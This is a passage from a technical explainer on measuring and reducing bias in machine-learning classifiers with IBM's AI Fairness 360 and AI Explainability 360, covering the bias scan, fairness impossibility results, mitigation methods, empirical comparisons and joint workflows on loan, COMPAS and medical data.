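The group metrics described so far require the user to name the groups. The *bias scan* looks for subgroups that nobody thought to check, such as women over 60 with no credit history. Zhang and Neill (2016) developed the method in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*. A subgroup can include one or more of each feature's values, so four features with five values each allow 31⁴ subgroups, or about 920,000. A fifth such feature raises the number to about 28.6 million.

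The scan scores a subgroup by how far its actual outcomes differ from the model's predicted probabilities. It assumes that the true odds are q times the predicted odds for everyone in the subgroup, and finds the q that fits best:

score = maximum over q of [log(q) × sum of yᵢ − sum of log(1 − pᵢ + q·pᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred. Suppose a model gives each of the 40 unprivileged borrowers a 10% chance of repaying, but 10 of them repay. The predicted odds are 1 to 9 and the actual odds are 1 to 3, so q is 3 and the score is 3.7. With 400 people and the same rates, the score would be 37, because the same gap is less likely to be due to chance in a larger group.

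The search avoids checking every subgroup:

1. Start with a subgroup, choose a feature at random and drop any restriction on it.
2. Find the values of that feature that give the highest score, with the other features held fixed.
3. Do the same for the remaining features, and repeat until the score stops rising.
4. Start again from other random subgroups and keep the best result.

Zhang and Neill prove that, with their score, the software can sort a feature's values and test only a few sets of them, which makes step 2 fast. The whole search can still miss the highest-scoring subgroup.

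With so many subgroups, some will look badly treated just by chance. Zhang and Neill therefore simulated outcomes as if the model's probabilities were correct, scanned the simulated data and checked how often a score as high as the one from the real data appeared. AIF360's function returns a subgroup and its score but doesn't run this test. The function's default penalty for complicated subgroups is practically zero, according to AIF360's documentation, so users who want a simple description have to raise it.

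In tests with artificial bias, Zhang and Neill compared the scan with lasso regression, a standard way to pick out the few factors that matter. Lasso was better at finding bias concentrated in one combination of features. When they spread the bias over several related combinations, the scan found it about 60% of the time and lasso about 25%.

They then applied the scan to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Among 2,085 people with no previous offences, the predicted reoffending rate was 38% and the actual rate was 29%. After correcting for previous offences, the scan found that the scores underestimated the risk for men under 25. It also found a subgroup of 202 women charged with misdemeanours whose predicted rate was 38% and actual rate was 21%. The result for women is less convincing, because the subgroup includes only those with risk scores of 2, 3, 6,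 9 or 10, and there is no obvious reason to group those scores.

"Privileged" also has a special meaning in the scan, where it describes a group whose predictions are more favourable than its outcomes. Bellamy and colleagues treat women as the privileged group in the COMPAS data. But one logistic regression trained on that data gave women an average 62% chance of not reoffending, although 66% of them did not reoffend, so the scan would class them as unprivileged. FACTS, a newer detector, compares what people in different subgroups would have to change to get a better decision.

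### Why the metrics conflict

Zhang and Neill found no significant bias by race in COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica had reported in 2016 that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of fairness.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define three conditions for a model that gives each person a probability. In the loan example they are:

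- *Calibration within groups*: in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who repay have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: people who default have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates from yes-or-no decisions to scores. A short argument shows that the three cannot all hold for the 100 borrowers unless the model is perfect:

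1. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals the share p who repay.
2. Call the average score of those who repay *a* and of those who default *d*. Balance means that *a* and *d* are the same in both groups.
3. A group's average score is p × a + (1 − p) × d. By step 1 this equals p, so d = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a).
4. In the privileged group p/(1 − p) is 40/20, so d = 2 × (1 − a). In the unprivileged group it is 10/30, so d = ⅓ × (1 − a).
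5. Both equations hold only if a = 1 and d = 0. Everyone who repays must have a score of 1, and everyone who defaults a score of 0.

The only other case in which all the conditions can hold is when the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to scores from any source, so having a loan officer assign them instead of a model would not remove the conflict.

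Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reaches a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. Within any group, the rates obey this equation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

For the privileged borrowers, this gives a false positive rate of 2 × 1/6 × 0.9 = 0.3, as in the table. If the unprivileged group had the same precision and true positive rate, its false positive rate would have to be 0.05, a sixth of the privileged group's. If the bank instead matched the groups' true and false positive rates, it would approve nine unprivileged borrowers who repay and nine who default. Precision would then be 50% for the unprivileged group and 86% for the privileged group.

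In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended it by showing that people rated high risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Chouldechova's equation shows that the error rates then had to differ. (In her paper "positive" means reoffending. AIF360 treats not reoffending as the favourable label, so ProPublica's false positives are false negatives in the toolkit.)

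For AIF360, which had 77 metrics by 2020, this means an imperfect model will almost always fail some of them when base rates differ. Some of the metrics overlap, since the 77 include differences and ratios of the same rates, and "recall" and "sensitivity" are other names for the true positive rate. But the toolkit includes both precision and error rates, so a bank could try every metric and publish the one that makes its model look best. As with explanation methods, the bank should choose its metric before seeing the results.

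The classifier in the example has lower precision and a lower true positive rate for the unprivileged group. The impossibility result does not require both to be lower, so it does not justify both gaps. A better model might improve the two measures together.

### Choosing by worldview

Bellamy and colleagues write that no single metric suits every context. Mahoney and colleagues advise using several, chosen with guidance from subject experts and key stakeholders in the organisation. They describe two opposing worldviews to help narrow the choice of group metrics.

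According to "We're All Equal", all groups have the same abilities, so a difference between groups in the data reflects bias in society or in the data itself. According to "What You See Is What You Get", the data accurately reflects ability. For example, if one group has lower scores on the SAT, a US university admissions test, someone with the first view would suspect the test of bias, and someone with the second would use the scores to compare applicants.

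For "We're All Equal", Mahoney and colleagues recommend statistical parity difference and disparate impact, which don't depend on whether the people approved later repaid. For "What You See Is What You Get", they recommend the average odds metrics, which rely on the labels being correct. They place metrics based on a single kind of error between the two views. The choice of metric changes the measured gap for the 100 borrowers, which is −0.45 by statistical parity difference and −0.2 by average odds difference.

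This guidance is incomplete because a belief about the data does not by itself determine what a bank ought to do. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) argues that the worldviews lead to these metrics only when combined with the aim that a model should not make existing disparities larger. If the groups are really equal, any gap in approvals is an increase, so the approval rates must match. If the labels are accurate, equal error rates are enough to keep the gap from growing. For instance, with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 in both groups, the gap in approvals would be 0.25, compared with a gap of 0.417 in the labels. Someone with a different aim, such as reducing the existing gap, could accept the same worldview and choose another metric.

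The bank often cannot test which worldview is right, either, because its records show who repaid but not how reliably the same people would have repaid with equal wages and equal access to credit.

Neither worldview accounts well for real differences caused by injustice. Young borrowers might truly default more often because employers underpay them. *Common fairness metrics*, from the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, treats an unjust reality as a reason for wanting equal approval rates, separate from inaccurate data. On this view, a bank could accept its records as accurate and still choose statistical parity.

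However, equal approval rates may not help the people they are meant to help. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) counts the usefulness of the predicted outcome as part of the moral case for a metric. Suppose the bank matched the privileged group's 70% approval rate by approving 28 of the 40 unprivileged applicants. Only ten of the 40 repaid, so at least 18 of those loans would end in default, leaving the borrowers with debt and a damaged credit record.

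## How AI Fairness 360 reduces bias

Once a bank has found a gap and chosen a metric, it can use AIF360 to reduce the gap at three points. *Pre-processing* changes the training data, *in-processing* changes how the model learns, and *post-processing* changes the decisions of a finished model.

As Bellamy and colleagues explain, the choice depends first on what the bank can access. A bank that trains its own model can use any of the three. If an outside firm trains the model on the bank's records, the bank can still change the records first. If the bank rents a finished scoring model, it can use only post-processing. Nearly all the algorithms also require data on which group each past borrower belonged to, so a bank that never recorded this can't use them.

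### Changing the training data

*Reweighing* leaves every record as it is but makes some records count for more in training. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, give the weight for each combination of group and label:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both

The top part is the share of people who would belong to the group and have the label if the two were unrelated. Combinations rarer than this get a weight above 1, and more common ones get a weight below 1. The table shows the calculation for the 100 past borrowers from the previous section, half of whom repaid.

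| | People | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, repaid | 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Privileged, defaulted | 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Unprivileged, repaid | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 20 |
| Unprivileged, defaulted | 30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 20 |

Both groups now have a weighted favourable rate of 0.5, and the statistical parity difference goes from −0.417 to 0. In training, misclassifying an unprivileged person who repaid counts three times as much as misclassifying one who defaulted. The ten unprivileged people who repaid account for a fifth of the total weight, so the model will depend heavily on whether those ten are typical.

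Reweighing always brings the weighted gap in the training data to 0, because the weights are calculated to do so. In AI Fairness 360's introductory tutorial, which calls the step "very effective", the gap in German Credit goes from 17 percentage points to 0. This is no evidence that a model trained on the data will treat the groups equally, because new applicants have no weights and the model can still use features that differ between the groups. When Bellamy and colleagues applied weights from one part of the census income data to held-out records, the gap in the labels went from −0.202 to −0.012 but did not reach 0.

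The *disparate impact remover* changes the features and leaves the labels alone. It ranks the people in each group by a feature such as income, then moves the values of people with the same rank in different groups towards a common value. If the median income is $50,000 in one group and $30,000 in the other, both medians might become $40,000. The order within each group stays the same, and the user can choose a partial repair. After a full repair, a model can no longer predict a person's group from income alone, but it might still do so from a combination of features, because the method repairs each feature separately.

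*Learned fair representations* replaces each person's record with a blend of a few prototypes. Unlike ProtoDash's prototypes, these are artificial records that the method creates. It looks for the prototypes that make this total as small as possible:

A₁ × error in rebuilding the records + A₂ × error in predicting the labels + A₃ × difference between the groups' use of the prototypes

The last part is 0 when each prototype accounts for the same share of both groups. The user sets the three weights.

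*Optimized pre-processing* learns probabilities for changing each kind of record, including its label. It keeps the new dataset as close as possible to the original while requiring that the groups' favourable rates be near a target and that no individual's record change too much on average. For the 100 borrowers, a crude version would relabel each unprivileged defaulter as a repayer with a probability of 1/3, and each privileged repayer as a defaulter with a probability of 1/4. Both groups would have a favourable rate of 50% on average, as with reweighing, but about 20 records would have false labels.

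Oldfield and colleagues ran AIF360's versions of all four methods and measured disparate impact in the labels, where 1 means equal rates:

| Dataset | Original | Reweighing | Learned fair representations | Disparate impact remover | Optimized pre-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.360 | 1.000 | 0.601 | 0.360 | 0.816 |
| COMPAS | 0.788 | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.906 |
| German Credit | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.897 | 0.927 |

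The learned fair representations algorithm got a perfect fairness score on German Credit by giving all 1,000 people the favourable label. On COMPAS, it cut the number of people with the favourable label from 2,795 to 161. Both datasets became useless for training, which the fairness metric alone would not show.

The disparate impact remover changes a dataset's features but not its groups or labels. Disparate impact in a dataset depends only on groups and labels, so the method's effect can appear only in the predictions of a model trained on the repaired features. Oldfield and colleagues conclude from unchanged dataset scores that the method does little by itself, but their test could not have shown an effect.

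### Changing the training

In-processing methods build fairness into the quantity that training tries to minimise. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) describes two general forms. One minimises the prediction error while keeping a measure of unfairness below a limit. The other minimises a single total:

prediction error + λ × unfairness

A larger λ gives more importance to fairness and usually costs some accuracy.

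The *prejudice remover* takes the second form and adds its penalty to logistic regression. Its measure of unfairness is the *mutual information* between the prediction and the protected attribute, which expresses how much one reveals about the other:

sum over groups and decisions of (share of people with both) × ln(rate of the decision in the group / overall rate)

The classifier in the previous section approved 70% of the privileged group and 25% of the unprivileged group, which gives a value of 0.10. If it had approved the same share of both groups, the value would be 0.

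*Adversarial debiasing* trains two models against each other. The predictor learns to predict repayment, and the adversary learns to guess the borrower's group from the predictor's output. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the output carries no information that it can use about the group. At each step, the software adjusts the predictor in the direction opposite to:

g − (part of g that lies along h) − α × h

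Here g is the direction in which the predictor's error rises fastest, and h is the corresponding direction for the adversary's error. The first term makes the predictions more accurate. The second removes the part of that change that would also affect the adversary's error, so that improving the predictor doesn't also make the adversary more accurate. The third increases the adversary's error, with a strength that the user sets through α.

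The *reductions approach* takes the first form, with a limit on unfairness. It turns the problem into a series of ordinary training runs, so it works with any learning algorithm that accepts a different cost for each mistake:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way.
2. Measure how far it exceeds the fairness limit.
3. Adjust the costs. If the classifier approves too few unprivileged people, for example, make it more expensive to refuse them.
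4. Train again with the new costs, and repeat.

AIF360 includes two versions of the reductions method for training fairer classifiers. *Exponentiated gradient* produces several classifiers and picks one at random for each decision. *Grid search* tries a fixed set of penalties for wrong predictions and keeps the single classifier with the best balance of error and fairness, whose decisions are easier for a bank to explain to an applicant.

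### Changing the decisions

*Equalized-odds post-processing* gives both groups the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate by changing some decisions at random. For each group, it chooses a probability *a* of keeping an approval and a probability *b* of turning a refusal into an approval:

new true positive rate = a × old rate + b × (1 − old rate)

The false positive rate follows the same formula. A *linear program*, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, finds the best values of *a* and *b* for the two groups.

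The classifier in the previous section had a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 for the privileged group, compared with 0.7 and 0.1 for the unprivileged group. The best solution keeps five out of six approvals in the privileged group and cancels the rest. In the unprivileged group, it keeps all the approvals and also approves one in six of the people the model refused. Both groups end up with a true positive rate of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.25.

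| | Before | After, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged people who would repay but get refused | 4 | 10 |
| Privileged people who would default but get approved | 6 | 5 |
| Unprivileged people who would repay but get refused | 3 | 2.5 |
| Unprivileged people who would default but get approved | 3 | 7.5 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 75% |

The bank has met its fairness target exactly but lost a lot of accuracy. It has also made some decisions random, so two privileged applicants with identical records could get different outcomes, and the bank could give the one it refused no reason except chance. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) had this problem with a similar method in Fairlearn, whose results changed between otherwise identical runs until Narla fixed the random seed.

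A *calibrated* version keeps the scores accurate as probabilities within each group, but equalises only one type of error or a weighted mix of two. It replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members of the group with the lower error with that group's average repayment rate, which closes the gap by making the group's predictions worse.

*Reject option classification* changes only uncertain decisions. If the uncertain band covers applicants with a 40% to 60% chance of repayment, the bank approves every unprivileged applicant in the band and refuses every privileged one, so an unprivileged applicant with a 45% chance gets a loan while a privileged applicant with a 55% chance does not. Bob, with a 31% chance, is outside the band, and the bank refuses him whatever his group. The software tries different bands and thresholds and picks the most accurate combination that keeps the chosen fairness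 metric within limits.

### Later additions

The reductions approach is the only method described so far that was not in the first release. AIF360's *Algorithms* lists three other additions. The *meta-algorithm* trains a classifier for a fairness metric that the user chooses. *GerryFair* sets up a game between a learner and an auditor, which looks for subgroups that the learner treats unfairly. *Deterministic reranking* builds fair ranked lists, for example of job candidates.

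OECD's *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)* lists two entries that are not on that page. *Fair data adaptation* uses a causal model to estimate what a person's features would have been if they had belonged to the other group. *Sensitive Set Invariance* and the related *Sensitive Subspace Robustness* aim for individual fairness by training a model to give similar predictions to people who differ only in ways linked to the protected attribute.

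### Methods that need the applicant's group

Some methods need each new applicant's group, not just the groups of past borrowers. All three of the original post-processing methods need it because they apply different rules to different groups. The disparate impact remover and optimized pre-processing need it because they transform an applicant's features according to group before the model can use them. The prejudice remover needs it because it learns separate weights for each group.

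Reweighing, adversarial debiasing and the reductions approach need to know each person's protected group only during training. Learned fair representations can also work without it after training, because the method maps everyone's features in the same way. This holds only if the bank removes the protected attribute from the model's features, since AIF360's datasets normally keep it there.

The law may limit which methods a bank can use. The rules vary with the country, the attribute and the type of decision, so the AI Fairness 360 tutorial's statement that it is illegal to base any decision on an applicant's age is too broad to rely on as legal advice. Reject option classification, a post-processing method, can approve one applicant and refuse another with a higher score explicitly because of their groups, so a lender should get legal advice before using it. Post-processing methods may therefore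 be the hardest to defend, even though they may be the easiest to add to a rented model.

### How often mitigation works

In 2018, Bellamy and colleagues ran the first comparison of the toolkit's nine original algorithms, using 25 random splits each of the census income, German Credit and COMPAS datasets. Reweighing and optimized pre-processing improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also improved fairness considerably, but it lost much more accuracy, and the researchers called it brittle. The two equalized-odds methods had little effect. The researchers recommended reweighing or optimized pre-processing for users who can modify the data, and reject option classification for those who have only a black-box model.

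Independent researchers have since run much larger tests, with less encouraging results. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 methods, 15 of them from AIF360, counting different settings of the same algorithm separately. The study covered eight prediction tasks and seven types of model, with 50 random splits each.

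Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases overall, in 59% when measured by statistical parity difference, and in only 24% when measured by the difference in error rates. Predictive performance fell significantly in 53% of cases on average across 11 measures, and in 66% when measured by accuracy. Both fairness and performance got worse in a quarter of individual runs.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods with a trivial baseline that replaces randomly chosen predictions with the most common label. This shrinks the gap between groups because a model that gives everyone the same label treats both groups alike. A method is worth using only if it loses less performance than the baseline for the same gain in fairness. Reweighing met this standard, or improved both fairness and performance, in 77% of runs. One setting of calibrated equalized odds did so in 13% and made both worse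 in 68%. Learned fair representations improved fairness most often, in 71% of cases, but also hurt performance the most.

In Chen and colleagues' results, the most reliable method was reweighing, which changes only the data. They suggest that it works well because it adds no noise to the features or labels. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes a plausible argument that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off instead, because a model can be trained for accuracy and fairness at the same time.

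The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of method. When the researchers set reject option classification to reduce statistical parity difference, it made both that metric and accuracy worse in only 1.3% of runs. The same setting made both average odds difference and accuracy worse in 22.6% of runs.

Newer results show the same pattern. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AIF360 to test several methods on four types of model. The table gives averages over those models and three random splits, with sex as the protected attribute. The gaps are absolute values, so lower is better.

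| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, no mitigation | 84.9% | 0.181 | 0.096 |
| Census income, adversarial debiasing | 84.1% | 0.048 | 0.218 |
| Census income, equalized odds | 82.6% | 0.105 | 0.037 |
| Census income, reject option | 77.6% | 0.036 | 0.157 |
| COMPAS, no mitigation | 64.6% | 0.284 | 0.221 |
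| COMPAS, adversarial debiasing | 65.0% | 0.348 | 0.269 |
| COMPAS, equalized odds | 60.9% | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| COMPAS, reject option | 64.7% | 0.057 | 0.042 |

On the census income dataset, adversarial debiasing removed most of the gap in favourable predictions but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates. On COMPAS, it widened both gaps. Reject option classification reduced accuracy by seven points on one dataset and did not reduce it on the other.

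Li and colleagues also prompted language models with 16 examples to make the same predictions. On average, the conventional mitigation methods were fairer and more accurate, even against GPT-5 on the census data. The comparison was uneven because the conventional models were trained on the whole training set. Fine-tuning a language model on all the data closed much of the gap but did not make it significantly fairer than the conventional methods.

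In the broadest test, *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) applied seven methods, most of them also in AIF360, to 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with five random splits for each. Many of the methods changed the fairness and performance scores by 0.01 or less. No method was consistently the best, and the rankings varied considerably between datasets and splits. The learned fair representations method sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

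Mitigation also seems to help more when the initial gap is large. Narla tested Fairlearn's method, which sets a separate threshold for each group, across several fields. It reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the groups' rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where they had differed by less than 5. There were few cases, and one dataset appears twice among them. Each of the five failures with large gaps disappeared when Narla either left out very small groups or chose the thresholds on held-back data. Li and colleagues' results for 30,000 credit customers fit the pattern. Reject option classification increased the gap between the sexes from only 0.021 to 0.027 and lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 78.7%.

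A bank therefore needs to test several methods on its own data, using more than one random split, rather than rely on a published ranking. Even reweighing made both fairness and performance worse in 12% of Chen and colleagues' runs, so a single test could easily make a good method look bad or a worse one look good.

### Combining several methods

Since the methods act at different points, a bank could use more than one. In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) tested 50 combinations of two or three AIF360 methods, along with nine single methods and a model without mitigation. They used logistic regression on four datasets, with three random splits.

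Without mitigation, 2% of the group metrics were within 0.01 of equality, compared with 12% when three methods were combined. The *F1 score*, which combines precision and the true positive rate, fell from 69% to 61% for the privileged group and from 63% to 49% for the unprivileged group. Three methods were no more likely than two to give the better fairness score, and they gave worse predictions 75% of the time, so the third was rarely worth adding.

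Some methods also worked badly together. Optimized pre-processing followed by GerryFair and then reject option classification was the combination that appeared most often among the ten best for each metric. With equalized-odds post-processing as the last step instead, it appeared most often among the ten worst.

### Making one group worse off

A fairness metric measures the gap between two groups, so it improves as much when the better-off group loses as when the worse-off group gains. Philosophers call the first case *levelling down*. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the field has adopted strict equality by default, and that enforcing it causes avoidable harm to everyone involved.

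Ghai and colleagues found evidence of this in the census income data. Thirteen of their interventions reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates, meaning the share of high earners whom the model wrongly labels as low earners. Only three of the thirteen lowered the rate for both men and women. The other ten raised it for at least one group. Five of these lowered the rate for women but raised it for men, and five did not lower it for women.

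In the example of the 100 borrowers, equalized-odds post-processing caused the bank to refuse six additional people in the privileged group who would have repaid, while the number of such refusals in the unprivileged group fell by an average of only 0.5. Equal opportunity difference went from −0.2 to 0, so a report that gave only that number would make the result look like a complete success.

Ghai and colleagues describe the reply that some of the losses may not be real, because the labels used to calculate the error rates may reflect past discrimination, as the "We're All Equal" view assumes. This reply is weaker for loans, where the label records whether the borrower actually repaid. Levelling down also differs from redistribution. A bank with a fixed number of loans to give cannot approve more young people without approving fewer older ones, and someone who thinks the old division was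 unjust will accept that.

Another reply keeps the aim of equality but limits how the bank may reach it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality between groups with a minimum for each group, based on how well off that group would be without any fairness requirement, so that levelling down is ruled out by definition.

Such a rule can cost a lender money, however. To raise the unprivileged group's true positive rate from 0.7 to 0.9 without changing decisions for the privileged group, equalized-odds post-processing would have to approve two thirds of the unprivileged people whom the model refused. Of these 20 additional loans, on average two would be repaid and 18 would default. A bank with individual scores could do better by approving the most promising of these applicants first. It could also collect information that no algorithm in AIF360 can supply,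 and information that predicts repayment more accurately for the unprivileged group might reduce the gap without harming anyone.

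## Using the two toolkits on one problem

When a bank uses AIF360 to narrow a gap, it gets a new model or new decisions, so explanations it made earlier with AIX360 may no longer apply. Using the toolkits together means deciding what to measure, what to explain and in which order. There is little research on how to do this.

### A rubric for explanation tools

In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) suggested in one sentence using the two toolkits together, but they did not test the idea. Their main contribution was a rubric of nine criteria for judging whether an explanation tool can help people find unfairness. They applied it to four tools, using models trained on the COMPAS data.

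| Criterion | Logistic regression coefficients | Random forest importance scores | LIME | AIX360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals imbalances in the data | no | no | yes | yes |
| Identifies the most influential features | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reveals problems from data preparation | no | no | no | no |
| Shows the effect of protected attributes that the user marks | no | no | no | no |
| Shows how the choice of model affected the result | no | no | no | no |
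| Uses a fairness metric to assess the whole model | no | no | no | yes |
| Identifies its target audience | no | no | no | yes |
| Presents explanations clearly enough for that audience | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Offers several types of explanation | no | no | no | yes |
| Criteria met | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

A "yes" means only that the tool has a relevant feature, regardless of how well it works. Some of the marks are also hard to defend. Alikhademi and colleagues credit LIME with revealing imbalances, but write in their discussion that it cannot detect biased data. They also credit AIX360 with a fairness metric, although its only two metrics, faithfulness and monotonicity, measure the quality of explanations.

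AIF360 fills one of AIX360's three gaps, because its users name the protected attributes and the groups to compare. It also supplies fairness metrics. It partly fills the gap on model choice, since a bank can calculate the same metric for several models, but the metric does not show why one model is less fair than another. Neither toolkit checks for problems that arise in data preparation.

### A joint workflow on medical data

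To apply both toolkits to one problem, a user needs data that suit both. AI Explainability 360's credit tutorial uses the FICO data, whose 23 features all come from credit files. None of them records race, sex or age, so AI Fairness 360 would have no groups to compare.

The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of people's health and medical care, is a better choice because both toolkits have a tutorial on it, although the tutorials prepare the data differently. AIF360's tutorial predicts whether someone had at least ten medical visits or nights in hospital, and compares white non-Hispanic people with everyone else. AIX360's tutorial predicts yearly spending and includes only non-Hispanic people who are black or white. A 1 in the race column means white in AIF360's version and black in AIX360's. Someone who took a metric from one tutorial and an explanation from the other would mix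 different people and outcomes, and might also reverse the groups.

AIF360's version is the better starting point because it already defines the groups. High use of care is the favourable label, since the model's purpose is to pick people for extra help with managing their care. A joint workflow could have these steps:

1. Summarise each group separately with ProtoDash, to see whether the typical records differ in age, health or insurance.
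2. Measure the gap in the labels with AIF360.
3. Train a model.
4. Measure the gap in its predictions on held-back data.
5. Explain the model as a whole with AIX360, then compare the explanations for the two groups.
6. Apply a mitigation method.
7. Repeat the measurements and explanations on the same people, with the same settings.

AIF360's notebook already covers measurement and mitigation. In the training labels, disparate impact is 0.482, so non-white people have the favourable label about half as often as white people. The table shows results for 3,166 test records. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of high users and the share of low users that the model identifies correctly.

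| Model | Balanced accuracy | Disparate impact | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.776 | 0.426 | −0.223 |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.486 | −0.114 |
| Logistic regression with reweighing | 0.754 | 0.752 | −0.004 |
| Random forest with reweighing | 0.759 | 0.569 | −0.061 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.688 | 0.841 | 0.148 |

Reweighing brought the disparate impact of the training labels to exactly 1, but neither model's predictions came close to that. The same weights helped logistic regression far more than the random forest. AIF360 measures this difference but doesn't explain it, so it makes sense to use AIX360 here.

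AIX360's tutorial shows roughly what the explanation of the whole model might look like. Its GLRM predicts spending from 37 terms and accounts for 14.4% of the variation, about the same as boosted trees (14.1%). One term subtracts $891 from the prediction if the person is black. This term comes 28th when the terms are sorted by size, so a reader could easily miss it.

The tutorial also has a BRCG model with two rules for identifying people with above-average costs. Neither rule uses race, but one requires a bachelor's degree and the other requires health insurance. The rules are right 80.9% of the time, but a model that never predicted above-average costs would be right 78.5% of the time.

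A GLRM model also makes it easy to compare groups, because its prediction is a sum. Each rule's contribution to the gap in average predictions is:

coefficient × (share of one group that satisfies the rule − share of the other group that does)

The race term contributes the full −$891 to the gap between black and white people. Another term adds $956 for private insurance. If 50% of black people and 70% of white people had private insurance, this term would contribute $956 × (0.5 − 0.7), or −$191.

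SHAP allows the same breakdown for a black-box model. Each person's SHAP values add up to the difference between their prediction and a reference value, so the differences between the groups' average SHAP values add up to the gap in average predictions. This works only if the user uses the same reference data for both groups. The result shows which features produce the gap in the model, but it is harder to determine whether this is valid evidence of bias.

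AIF360's notebook uses LIME only after reweighing, and only for two people, both low users of care. It includes no explanations of the original model, so readers cannot see what reweighing changed. Race is still among the features, so the new model might have narrowed the gap by raising non-white people's scores because of their race. Explaining the same people before and after reweighing would help to check this.

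The notebook then applies the reweighed model to data from two later survey panels. Disparate impact was 0.806 in the first and 0.744 in the second. AIF360 describes this as a noticeable drift but the model as "still within specs", although 0.744 is below its own target of at least 0.8. The second panel's value is also close to the 0.752 from the original test, which makes the drift less striking. Retraining the model on the first panel raised disparate impact in the second to 0.830. A bank that retrains its model this way would have to redo its explanations each time.

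### How mitigation affects explanations

Reweighing causes the fewest problems because it leaves every feature unchanged, so a rule about income still refers to the person's real income. But AIX360's tutorial trains BRCG and GLRM without weights. A user can work around this by drawing a new training set in which each record's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. If 100 records were drawn this way from the 100 borrowers in the earlier sections, the ten unprivileged people who repaid would each appear about twice.

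The disparate impact remover keeps the features but changes their values. If it moves an applicant's income from $50,000 to $40,000, a rule about incomes below $45,000 would apply to the applicant even though they earn more than that. The bank would have to translate the reason back into real incomes before giving it to the applicant.

Learned fair representations cause a more serious problem. A column may still be named "income", but its values are blends of artificial prototypes and not anyone's actual income. Rules trained on these records would be easy to read but misleading. The bank can still use LIME or SHAP if it treats the transformation and the model as a single function from the applicant's original record to the prediction. However, this gives only a post-hoc explanation, and the bank loses the option of a directly interpretable model.

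In-processing does not change the data, but it may limit the choice of model. Adversarial debiasing produces a neural network, which needs a post-hoc explanation. The prejudice remover produces a logistic regression whose weights are readable, but each group has its own set, so the same debt can count differently for applicants from different groups.

After post-processing, the bank's decision can differ from the model's prediction, so explaining the model no longer explains the decision. In the earlier equalized-odds example, the software randomly cancelled seven of the model's approvals in the privileged group. If the bank ran SHAP on the model for one of those seven people, it would get reasons for approving the loan.

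Reject option classification involves no randomness, but it creates a similar problem. SHAP can show why the model gives a privileged applicant a 55% chance of repayment. But the bank refuses the loan because the applicant is in the privileged group and the score falls in the uncertain band, and an honest explanation would have to include both reasons.

A bank can also explain the changes that bias mitigation makes to its predictions. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) does this much as DeltaXplainer does, by training a decision tree to predict whether mitigation changed each person's prediction. A small tree that predicts the changes accurately gives a readable description of who was affected. Changes made by the paper's own mitigation method, RBMD, could generally be described with simpler trees than changes made by other methods with similar performance.

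BRCG could learn rules from the same labels, and Interpretable Model Differencing is designed for this kind of comparison. When the changes are random, however, rules can identify only the people at risk of a change. In the equalized-odds example, rules could show that every changed decision in the privileged group was originally an approval, but not which approvals the software would cancel.

### FACTS: looking for groups with fewer ways to get approved

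AIF360 has one method based on explanations, FACTS (Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups). It compares what people in different groups could change to turn a refusal into an approval. Researchers call this possibility *recourse*. Like the bias scan, FACTS searches for badly treated subgroups.

Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, define an *action* as a set of changes to a person's features. Its effectiveness for a group is the share of refused people in the group whom it would get approved. FACTS uses this measure in a search with four steps:

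1. Take everyone whom the model refused.
2. List possible actions and count how many people each would get approved.
3. Do the same within subgroups, such as people with a certain level of education.
4. Rank the subgroups by how much recourse differs between the protected groups within them.

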